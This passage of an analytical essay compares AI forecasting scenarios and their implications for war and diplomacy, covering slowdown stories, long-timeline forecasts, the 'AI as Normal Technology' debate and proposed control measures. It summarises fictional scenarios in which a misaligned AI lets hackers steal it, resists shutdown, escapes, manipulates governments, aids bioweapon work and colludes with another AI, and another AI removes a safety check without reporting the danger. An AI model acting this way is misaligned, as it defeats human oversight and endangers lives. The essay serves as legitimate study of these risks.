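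Harms has little faith in human diplomacy. He predicts that many talks about cooperation will collapse "for stupid human reasons", and he would expect the American and Chinese governments to continue research in secret even if they agreed to slow down. Enthusiasts for faster progress could also take the models to other countries. Misaligned AIs might escape too, and he suggests that India, Russia or Saudi Arabia would gladly host one in return for its help. He finds a treaty between the United States and China plausible in 2028, but by then AIs would be helping to write it. Like the AIs in the race ending of *AI 2027*, they would avoid open war because it wastes resources, not to benefit humans.

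### A slowdown caused by depression and war

In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, Yitz imagines events that hold back AI progress for about five years. A trade war grows into what people call a "Second Great Depression" in late 2025, and many small AI companies fold. Hoping to revive its share price, OpenBrain releases a model months early that is less well aligned than the public has come to expect. By early 2026 America is mostly cut off from Taiwanese chips, and OpenBrain reuses old ones because no competitor is close enough to threaten it.

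China is worse off. Nearly all its chips are old or smuggled, and it cannot keep up even with a slow-growing rival. In late 2026 it invades Taiwan, a year or two earlier than planned. The United States stays out, partly because it now imports so little from the island. The invasion mostly succeeds, but engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their factory before Chinese forces can take it. China and the United States both start building replacements, which will take more than four years.

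In this story, the events that slow AI down make war more likely. As in a preventive war, China attacks because it expects to fall further behind. Slow progress does not remove that motive, because the gap between China and America is growing even though neither is advancing quickly. The trade war also makes an invasion less risky for China by weakening America's economic reason to defend Taiwan.

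The rivalry becomes less urgent once the factory is gone, because neither side can get many more chips. The American president limits the share of chips that OpenBrain may use. China pools its resources and steals American weights and research almost at will. Its best model, A1, is somewhat better than DeepCent's best human researcher, but running thousands of copies only triples the speed of research. The copies think too much alike, so together they are worth about ten extremely fast colleagues. One commenter, mishka, doubted that making the copies think differently would be so hard, and suggested that much depends on this. In late 2027 China releases A1 to the public, having decided that A1 is worth more to the economy than as a military secret.

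The story ends without an agreement between the two governments. Yitz closes with the hope that activists can persuade the two leaders to limit new chip factories until researchers know how to align AI, and cites nuclear arms control as a precedent. Limiting chip factories would be sensible because they are few, enormous and slow to build, which makes them harder to hide than a training run. But nothing in the story suggests that either leader wants such a treaty, since both are building as fast as they can and one has just conquered Taiwan.

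Kokotajlo called the chip shortage a plausible outcome but complained that the story ends too soon, and asked Yitz what would happen in 2028 and 2029. Another commenter, StanislavKrym, suggested that the loss of Taiwan might leave the US and China level, and that both could reach dangerous, poorly aligned AI by 2030 or earlier. Neither would then have a lead it could use to work on safety, and if only one of them stopped to fix its AI, the other's misaligned AI would be stronger. A delay caused by a chip shortage helps only if people use it to solve the alignment problem or negotiate.

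### A plateau in the technology

In the Plateau scenario, Özcan and colleagues assume the technology itself reaches a limit. AI companies use up the good data on the internet, and artificial data is expensive and ineffective. The companies then train agents by trial and error, using programs called verifiers to check whether each task was done correctly. This works well for narrow tasks, but every field needs its own verifier, and agents often learn to trick the verifier without learning the task.

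In this scenario, the largest public models of mid-2026 still use more than 100 times as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, because investors had paid for the data centres before the economy worsened. Funding then runs out, so progress can stop without an invasion. The shortage has political as well as technical causes, since a trade war between the United States and China raises building costs and investors are worried about a recession.

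Relations between the United States and China remain tense and the trade war continues, but defence analysts stop believing AI will give either side a decisive military edge. Both governments keep funding AI that can attack computer networks, as one priority among many. In terms of the bargaining model, the expected shift in power has become too small to be worth a war. Europe also benefits, and one European country's top company almost catches up with the leading American and Chinese companies by the end of 2025.

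In early 2027 the top company, FrontierAI, gambles on a training run five times larger than that of any public model, and the two endings depend on the result. In "A bright winter" the new agent is only slightly better. AI shares crash and many start-ups close, but people keep using the tools they have, and the slower pace gives them time to adapt. Cybercrime rises, though large companies and essential services use AI to defend themselves well. Nobody uses AI to create a new biological weapon, partly because biological models remain too weak and partly because new international protocols make the supply chain safer. The main agreement is a modest, voluntary framework on biosecurity, negotiated through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

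In "Decentralised mayhem" the gamble succeeds. Four months later a second American company, OmniAI, matches the breakthrough and publishes its model weights, with safeguards meant to stop anyone retraining the model for crime. A group of researchers breaks the safeguards in December 2027, and uncensored copies spread online. Criminals use them to automate hacking. Ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, cripples retailers, delivery networks and local governments.

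Governments make the crisis worse by ignoring attacks that hurt their rivals. Hackers take over thousands of American servers and hide where the stolen data is going. The authorities shut down the infected machines, causing billions in damage. The crisis eventually leads the United States, the European Union and China to pass matching laws against publishing the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, less than a tenth of the computation used to train the largest public models of mid-2026. Models already online cannot be recalled, and mostly Western countries attend the next AI summit.

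The matching laws are among the more believable agreements in these stories. All three governments have suffered from the same problem, and none gives up a military advantage, because each can still build large models in private. Enforcement is fairly simple, since everyone can see a published model, although an anonymous leak would be hard to trace. For the same reasons, the laws are little evidence of whether governments could agree to stop building powerful AI in secret.

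The two endings are of limited use for judging the effects of slow progress, because the worse one, "Decentralised mayhem", begins with a breakthrough that restarts progress. Comparing them shows the danger of a sudden advance that anyone can download while defences are weak, but not that a long plateau leads to chaos.

The Centre for Future Generations stopped updating its scenarios in April 2025, and progress since then has contradicted the main technical premises of one of them, Plateau. In Plateau, progress has largely levelled off by late 2026, and agents still lose their way in long tasks. But in November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that the best public models could complete some software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, and that the length of task they could manage was doubling about every 3.6 months. Funding also continued. The economist Jason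 Furman judged that month that data-centre construction was set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history.

AI could still plateau later, at a far more capable level than in this scenario. Defence analysts might find that less reassuring, because a plateau is calming only if it comes before AI matters much in war. A halt at a higher level could leave one country with a lasting advantage.

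### Decades instead of years

The longest delay comes from an economic forecast by Ege Erdil, a former researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he gives a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work, meaning every job people can do from home on a computer. He puts the chance of this happening within ten years at around 30 per cent.

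Part of the argument rests on revenue. Remote workers worldwide earn perhaps $20 trillion a year, so an AI industry that had automated all remote work should earn a similar amount. If the revenue of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But from early 2023 its annual revenue had grown by a steady $20 billion or so each quarter, and at that rate it would take centuries. Erdil chooses a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30 per cent each time revenue doubles. The precedent is internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly.

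A separate estimate based on compute gives a similar date. Erdil assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the human brains it replaces. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, all the brains in the world perform roughly 10²⁵. Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform only about 4 × 10²¹ in late 2024. If prices keep falling at the current rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year, data centres would reach 10²⁶ in about 20 years. The figures for the brain and for future spending are very uncertain, so this is only a rough check on the date.

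Erdil also doubts that AI could set off an intelligence explosion by improving its own software, because research is messier than writing code and progress needs experiments and real-world data as well as ideas. Erdil gives about a 10 per cent chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms will improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. If the arguments against such an explosion fail, Erdil would put the chance at about 50 per cent.

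Erdil's forecast has consequences for war and diplomacy, although it includes no scenario for either. In the invented example from bargaining theory, a rise in power spread over 20 years is slow enough to avoid a preventive war. Harms, who fears the next few years, thinks humanity would probably be safe if it reached 2050 without handing the planet over to AI or causing some other disaster. He wants people to prepare for a slow future too, by working on problems such as climate change and relations between states, because there would be no superintelligence to solve them.

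A long wait could still end in a sudden transition. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put human-level AI in 2045 or later but expect the economy to double every year afterwards. If two countries had equal economies and one began doubling every year while the other grew at 5 per cent a year, the first would be nearly seven times as large as the second after three years. The shift in power would be about as sudden as the one in *AI 2027*, but decades later.

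Still, a rival would have years to see this shift coming and to copy it. The growth Erdil describes depends on automating much of the economy, with new factories, chips and data, and no single laboratory could do that in secret. Bombing a few data centres would not stop that growth, which makes a preventive attack less attractive. But the longer timeline might make the United States, rather than China, the side that expects to decline. America's advantage in chips is the most important factor over two years, while over twenty China could build its own chip industry and make more use of its strength in manufacturing.

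Recent progress makes the 20-year median look too long. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time in October 2025, and Anthropic reported 41 per cent for its newest model in November 2026. Freelance projects are only a part of remote work, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. But anyone who forecasts gradual automation over two decades has to explain such a large gain in one year.

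### From armies to criminals?

Slower progress might leave more room for criminals, who need only a model that is good enough, even if it makes governments less likely to fight. Cybercrime appears in all the stories of slow progress that describe everyday life, and it rises even in the bright winter. In Yitz's story, amateurs break into almost any software more than a year old, and terrorists use an old OpenBrain model that anyone can download. Harms imagines AI agents loose on the internet, earning money by flattery and begging.

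These crimes happen because capable models are already widely available, which would be just as true in a fast takeoff. A slowdown gives criminals time to learn to use the models and gives free models time to catch up with the best private ones, but it also gives defenders time to repair old software before something more dangerous comes along. The Centre for Future Generations concludes that openly published models encourage innovation and prevent a few companies from holding all the power, but only if societies build strong defences against misuse. Whether a slowdown helps criminals or defenders more depends on how quickly those defences improve.

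So slow progress does not simply shift violence from states to criminals. Yitz's story has both an invasion and a wave of hacking. In Plateau, war between the great powers becomes less likely because the generals find AI disappointing, and crime gets out of control only after a powerful model is published. Even then, the damage is in the billions of dollars, far less than a nuclear war would cause.

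The two kinds of violence are also connected. In "Decentralised mayhem", governments tolerate criminals who attack rival countries, and the attackers hide their locations. A government whose hospitals or power stations stopped working might not be able to tell whether a gang or a foreign army was responsible, and might retaliate against the wrong country. The cyber crisis that Özcan and colleagues describe does not go that far. Whether a real one would depends on how well governments can trace an attack and whether they are willing to help a rival catch the attackers.

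## What happens if AI is a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its economic and social effects to take decades, even if AI keeps improving quickly. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that a disappointing new model is not evidence for their view, nor is a breakthrough evidence against it. They offer the thesis both as a prediction and as advice on how to treat AI.

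### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor separate stages that people often lump together. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process by which use grows, and it may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work. A set of slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives each stage an example, a measure and some speed limits:

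| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps its users | Products must be reliable as well as able |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

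The gap between ability and reliability explains much of the delay in making products. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, which it could do freely because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improve by practising, but a crash can kill someone, so developers could add harder roads only gradually, over more than two decades. AI agents that book travel or deal with customers have a milder form of this problem. They also need knowledge that organisations have never written down, and may have to learn it separately in each industry.

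Adoption is slow too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis. It had done well in Epic's own tests, but in hospital use it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Even in safer work, many people can use AI but only for a small share of their time. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

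The last stage can take the longest. Electricity did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station. The gains came after factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines, changed how they hired and trained people, and gave workers more autonomy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI, even if AI research speeds up without limit, because they think both benefits and risks come mainly from using AI rather than developing it.

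### Would laboratories and armies wait?

Scott Alexander wrote the fullest reply for the AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He thinks the boldest users, not the most careful, set the pace of adoption. He cites surveys in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and lawyers' use of AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Many of these people did not wait for their institutions to approve.

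The *AI 2027* scenario depends on only three groups adopting AI quickly: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies already use their own models. In one survey, 51 per cent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in mid-2025, over a year earlier than it does in the scenario.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures do not distinguish access from real use. Their guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for jobs such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 per cent between 2023 and 2024. They also report that fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used its more powerful "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them.

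This argument for slow adoption is convincing for hospitals, but less so for AI companies and armies. Armies also take time to learn to use new technology, and commanders have reason to distrust a weapon that sometimes fails. But a government that fears a war will take risks no hospital would accept. The military balance could therefore shift well before AI's effects appear in productivity statistics.

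The two sides disagree most about AI that improves itself. The AI Futures Project expects this to begin within two to ten years and to remove most of the speed limits. Alexander points out that a teenager can learn to drive passably in ten or twenty hours, so self-driving cars may have taken decades because current AI learns poorly from experience, which could change. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the real bottlenecks come from having to test and use AI in the world, and that a better design cannot remove them. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this kind of self-improvement.

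### Intelligence, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" misleads people about the danger of AI. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, thanks to better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but not that its power must grow too. They would rather limit that power, whereas many AI safety researchers doubt that anyone can keep a very capable AI from gaining power and so try to make sure it has good goals.

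They suggest several ways to do this, some of which come from older fields such as computer security:

- Auditors can test a system before release and at intervals afterwards.
- Monitoring can alert people when a system behaves unexpectedly.
- Circuit breakers can stop a system that crosses a set threshold.
- Under the rule of "least privilege", each program gets only the access it needs for its task.
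- Simpler, more reliable AIs can supervise stronger ones, an idea from recent research on AI safety.

They don't want a human to approve every decision, because the human would soon approve them without checking. They expect a growing share of jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it. They think companies will mostly do this without being forced, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

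Alexander agrees that such controls would work on AI of roughly human ability, but doubts that they would contain a superintelligence. Ordinary computer security assumes that attackers have limited resources. An intelligence agency facing a hostile state can't assume that, so it also checks whether its own staff are loyal, which is closer to alignment than to control. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI will not become much more capable than people working with AI.

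*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that this is true almost by definition, since any improvement in AI also improves the human-and-AI team. In chess, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human with a computer could beat the best computer alone, but by about 2013 the human added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess, which rewards fast calculation, but predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Protein structures are a harder case for them, because human methods for predicting them levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent.

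This dispute matters less for war than for the risk of losing control of AI. An AI that stays under human control could still decide the outcome of a war, so even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about control, a government would have reason to fear a rival's AI.

### The arms race the essay leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor define an AI arms race as a contest in which companies, governments or armies deploy increasingly powerful AI without enough oversight. Among companies, they consider this an old problem with known remedies. American meatpackers and steamboat owners neglected safety as long as other people bore the cost, and regulation ended the race by making the businesses pay instead. With self-driving cars, safety and commercial success have gone together. Waymo, which has a strong reputation for safety, pulled ahead, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence. Social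 media is a less encouraging case, because it is hard to prove that a particular algorithm caused a particular harm.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that countries have no straightforward reason to race, since a country that deploys unsafe AI will suffer most of the accidents itself. It compares AI to nuclear power. Governments raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no comparable race to build power stations, and fear of accidents close to home turned many people against them.

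Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument, saying it needs a separate and deeper analysis. So their essay gives no reason to think that states won't race for AI weapons, as they do in *AI 2027*. Alexander adds that civilian and military AI are hard to separate. OpenAI and Google, not traditional arms makers, build America's best AI, so a government that wants it for the armed forces will hesitate to restrain them.

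Some researchers have doubted that a military AI race exists. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argued that the rivalry between the United States and China did not meet a standard test for an arms race, because neither country was spending enough on military AI. The 2025 contracts, worth $800 million, would not change that by themselves, since they equal only about a thousandth of America's annual defence budget. But military budgets may now be a poor measure, because private investors pay for most of the technology.

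### Resilience or nonproliferation?

Nonproliferation policies limit who can obtain powerful AI, for example through export controls on chips, licences for developers or bans on publishing model weights. Narayanan and Kapoor think these will fail because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also worry that if society relies on a handful of models, a flaw in one would expose everybody who used it, and a leak would catch society unprepared.

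They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and keep working. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would put more effort into email filters and secure browsers than into getting models to refuse. They would screen orders for dangerous materials to guard against biological weapons. They also favour competition and open models, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

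The later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) estimates that nonproliferation can delay the spread of AI capabilities by a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Controls on nuclear weapons have been easier to enforce because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but they still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

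Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the same essay that attackers don't have to wait for slow diffusion. A criminal gang or a military hacking unit can use a new model without the reorganisation a factory would need. Their optimism about misuse therefore rests on a different argument, that defenders can gain more from AI than attackers do. They point out that tools for finding software flaws have been freely available for years and mostly help defenders. But they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they doubt that the American government is good at the patient work resilience requires.

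Alexander replies that most practical nonproliferation proposals are rules for large companies or treaties between countries, which would not harm open-source developers. He also doubts that governments can respond faster to a crisis when AI is everywhere. He suggests that sanctions on a terrorist group are easier to tighten in a world with a few large banks than in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The value of a few months' delay depends on the speed of the takeoff. It is small if AI takes decades to change the world, but in *AI 2027* a few months determine the outcome.

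### Common ground

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in the magazine *Asterisk*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft, and Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors revised it until they all agreed. The article came out of a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

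Both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both also agree that if people built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all. They made several dated predictions:

- By 2027 or 2028, AI could match or beat human experts on all the benchmarks in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.
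- Strong AGI is unlikely before 2029, and at the start of that year life will probably still look much as it did in 2025.
- At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably.

The three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. The article also predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own. That prediction has already proved wrong in mathematics, where an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in 2026.

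They also agree that companies should disclose their safety measures, allow independent audits and protect whistleblowers, and that governments should hire enough experts to follow what the companies are doing. They oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They all consider a secret intelligence explosion dangerous and want governments to watch for one. The article's eleven points don't include a proposal to slow AI down.

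Narayanan and Kapoor say a middle position is surprisingly hard to find, despite so much agreement. They regard the two accounts as worldviews with different theories of how technology changes society, so someone who combines parts of each may contradict themselves. If they are wrong, they expect to be completely wrong. They also decline to describe 2035 or 2045, despite repeated requests from the *AI 2027* team, because they think the future depends too much on human choices.

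Still, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can accept their economic arguments and reject their safety arguments, because the two hardly overlap. *AI is Not Normal Technology* does roughly this, granting that they may be right about jobs in 2035 but rejecting their view of the risks. For the prospects of war, it is worth considering a mixed case in which the economy adopts AI over decades but armies and hackers adopt it in a few years.

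### Power follows adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who applies the same distinction to the rise and fall of great powers. In *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), Ding argues that inventing a major technology matters less than putting it to use across the economy. He follows newer research that gives more weight in Britain's rise to the spread of iron machinery through many industries than to the cotton textile inventions historians once credited. Colleges and institutes that taught ordinary mechanics helped the machinery spread. The United States later overtook Britain without making the most sophisticated machines. By 1907, American factories had more than twice as much machine power per worker as those of Britain or Germany.

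Two other rivals led in inventing new technologies but fell behind in using them. In the ChinaTalk interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding says the Soviet Union had plenty of scientists, but its planned economy could not spread computers widely. Japan won large shares of the market for consumer electronics and some semiconductor parts in the 1980s, but trained too few software engineers to computerise the rest of its economy. Such technologies often take four or five decades to have their full effect. Ding expects economic strength to turn into military strength later.

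By this standard, Ding thinks the United States is well placed. In 2024 he counted 159 American universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China. He also thinks no country can monopolise a foundational technology, so he doesn't expect American export controls to cut China off from AI. But the university count is a crude measure, and China's strength in manufacturing might help it adopt industrial AI quickly.

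Ding's argument may also apply poorly to weapons. The atomic bomb changed the military balance in 1945 without first spreading through the economy. AI's military value may resemble that of the bomb, or that of electricity, which benefits armies slowly and in many ways.

### War and treaties in a normal world

If AI resembles electricity, being first is not worth a war. Suppose AI eventually raises a country's chance of winning a war by 0.5, as in the earlier bargaining example, but the effect builds up evenly over 40 years. A country that starts one year before an equally capable rival then leads by at most a fortieth of this, or 0.0125. The combined costs of war in that example were 0.2, which is 16 times as large.

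The gap would be bigger if one country adopted AI much faster than the other. But a rise from 0.3 to 0.8 over 40 years would still give the other side no reason to attack, since about eleven years was slow enough for peace in that example. Bombing also couldn't undo a rival's advantage in engineering schools and well-run factories.

A treaty to halt AI development would also lose most of its purpose, since it would deprive both countries of useful technology to prevent an intelligence explosion that was not going to happen. Agreements to restrict particular uses of AI would still be worth having. *The Path of Most Resistance*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, lists treaties that followed earlier technologies, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Outer Space Treaty. These restrict certain uses but leave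 chemists, biologists and satellite companies free to work. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be similar, and both camps already support the principle.

RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. Governments could also agree to notify one another when an AI system causes harm across a border. Such deals require little of either side, so they should be easier to reach than a halt to development, but they may be harder to verify. Inspectors can see whether a large data centre is running, but they might not detect a software change that removes a drone's need for human approval.

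War would still be possible, because the bargaining argument removes only one motive for it. Ding dates the Second Industrial Revolution from about 1870 to 1914, the year the First World War began. The slow spread of electricity and machine tools did not prevent that war, and it helped to arm the countries that fought it. Countries could still fight over Taiwan, or for reasons unrelated to AI, and use AI to choose targets and guide drones.

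It also depends on leaders knowing what kind of technology they are dealing with. Even if AI is a normal technology, a government would attack if it wrongly believed that the chance of a sudden jump in its rival's power was above 44 per cent, the threshold in the earlier example. Leaders in both countries already talk as if the country that invents a technology takes all the gains from it. Xi Jinping has linked past industrial revolutions to "disruptive technological innovation", and Joe Biden spoke of the need to "own the future". *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review of Ding's book from the Foundation for American Innovation, connects this way of thinking to the emphasis on reaching AGI before the other country.

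If AI is a normal technology, the danger of war could even last longer. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps worries about miscalculation in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people would necessarily recognise AGI even after it was built. If they are right, the ambiguous period might last for decades, with a new scare after each impressive model. Ding thinks Americans have often overestimated their rivals' technology, and notes that in a late-1980s poll, more of them saw Japan as a threat to national security than saw the Soviet Union as one. That fear passed without a war, but Japan is a weak precedent for China because it was an ally and had no nuclear weapons.

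## What happens if several companies are level at the front?

In *AI 2027*, the American company OpenBrain leads its domestic rivals by three to nine months. Steven Veld shortens that lead in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published in early 2026. In his scenario, OpenBrain enters 2027 only one month ahead of two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, while China's DeepCent is a little over six months behind. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the plot turns and consider them at least plausible.

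Veld kept the original's year and fast takeoff to make the comparison clear. Veld thinks much of the story could equally happen in 2030 or 2035, because it depends more on how fast the takeoff is than on when it begins. The other large change is that Agent-4, OpenBrain's misaligned AI, resists being shut down, whereas in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* it lets its makers do so.

### Three American companies become one

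At the start of 2027, OpenBrain has the best AI researcher, NeuroMorph has the best AI programmer, and Elaris sells a very reliable personal assistant. China steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 and uses them to build its own model, Deep-1. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph then let their models reason in "neuralese", an internal code that carries more information than words but that people cannot read. Elaris finds that neuralese makes bad behaviour harder to catch, so it keeps its model's reasoning in readable text and falls behind.

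The companies need revenue to pay for more data centres, so in the spring they release agents that can do much of the work of software engineers and other remote workers. Unemployment jumps. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 to update its drug-dispensing software, and the AI removes a rarely used safety check to speed it up. Four intensive-care patients die. Neuro-2's records show that it had identified the danger but did not report it. After protests in several states, Congress orders the companies to give their model weights to the Department of Energy for security tests. It also provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

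NeuroMorph responds by raising safety's share of its compute from 4 to 9 per cent. Elaris spends 7 per cent and OpenBrain 3 per cent. NeuroMorph has most success with probes for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Elaris builds on this research to train Elara-3, which reasons in neuralese but behaves honestly.

In September OpenBrain's Agent-4 develops long-term goals that conflict with those of its makers. It expects them to find out, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. In China the copy makes a pact with Deep-1, which is also misaligned. The two AIs combine their work so closely that neither could seize power without the other.

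When the press learns of Agent-4's behaviour in October, NeuroMorph merges into Elaris, and NeuroMorph's shareholders receive 40 per cent of the new company. The American government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against humans, but Agent-4 casts enough doubt on the evidence that human experts cannot be sure. The president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down anyway, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. China freezes its copies of Agent-4 too, but by then Deep-1 is nearly as capable, and DeepCent renames it Deep-2. Other copies of Agent-4 escape to computers around the world.

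By early November the United States has fallen behind China for the first time. The president uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, where more than 300,000 automated researchers improve Elara-3. Elaris now uses a fifth of its compute for alignment and control. The close race between American companies ends after less than a year, before anyone threatens war.

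### One escaped AI, many governments

On 5 November Agent-4 publishes its own weights and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It claims that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and it offers to help their countries keep up. The United States threatens sanctions against any government that runs Agent-4. It also offers to divide 15 per cent of its AI compute among countries that let American inspectors search their data centres for the escaped AI, and to give those countries access to Elara-3. America's closest allies get a vote on any decision that might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

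More than a dozen countries refuse the offer, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan. They have a fair reason, since it leaves them dependent on the United States and does not guarantee access to later models. They start using Agent-4 for minor tasks. Agent-4 secretly helps criminals and then helps governments fight the crime wave, which makes those governments trust it more. As tension rises, several of them let it choose targets for drones and cruise missiles, and it secretly gains access to the military software of others. It also helps terrorists prepare biological weapons. Neither Agent-4 nor Deep-2 gets into any country's nuclear command systems.

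The two AIs estimate that they have only a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, and they expect that chance to fall because America's compute will soon make Elara-3 far stronger than they are. The countries that host Agent-4 expect to grow relatively weaker for the same reason. The AIs and these countries are all like the declining state in the bargaining model, which may do better to fight now than later.

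On 4 December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran calls the strike defensive and promises more until the United States stops improving its AI. Russia and China warn that further progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States, which has just regained a narrow lead, is tempted to ignore the warnings, but Elara-3 advises against it. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 had hoped for a wider war that would cripple human defences. They decide they probably won't get one and approach Elara-3 with an offer.

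Elara-3 can have the Earth, which the other two care little about. Deep-2 will get half of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 will get a quarter, and Elara-3 will manage a quarter for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much stronger than any of Agent-4's hosts. The White House agrees. Other governments learn only of a public arms control treaty, which a new AI called Consensus-1 will enforce. They do not know that Consensus-1 will also enforce the division of space.

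Consensus-1 needs special chips, and making enough of them will take nearly a year. For the first few months of 2028, the signatories switch off about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train AI on them. Intelligence agencies search for hidden chips and hope to keep them below 5 per cent of the total. Companies had been using only 13 per cent of AI compute to serve customers, which limits the effect on users, but the shutdown still throws the economy into disarray. The signatories then fit large data centres with tamper-resistant devices that show auditors whether anyone is training AI, and restore the fast connections. The first special chips are ready by spring, and the data centres gradually come back online. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips, and a speed limit replaces the ban on AI progress.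 Elara-3 later helps to overthrow the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes. Humans settle their quarter of space under an American-led world government.

### Why does the stronger side pay so much?

Agent-4 and Deep-2 have a 10 per cent chance of winning a war, yet they get three-quarters of space. If both sides valued every part of space equally, the two AIs should accept any share above 10 per cent rather than fight. The United States has a 90 per cent chance of keeping everything, so it should give up 75 per cent only if the war itself would do at least as much harm as losing 65 per cent of space.

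Veld gives two reasons for the concession: Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause, and it is risk-averse, like the humans it represents. If risk aversion were the only reason, Elara-3 would have to think a quarter of space was at least 90 per cent as good as the whole to prefer a certain quarter to a 90 per cent chance of all of it. That may be reasonable, because a quarter of the universe is more than humans could use for a very long time, and losing the gamble would mean losing the Earth. Agent-4 and Deep-2 care much more about how much of space they get. They also expect to become irrelevant if they wait, so the risk of destruction deters them less.

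A reader of the AI Futures Project post pointed out that the two AIs must show Elara-3 their weapons to make the threat believable, but also need to keep the weapons hidden. Veld replied that the AIs would attack at once if the talks failed, leaving Elara-3 little time to use what it had learned.

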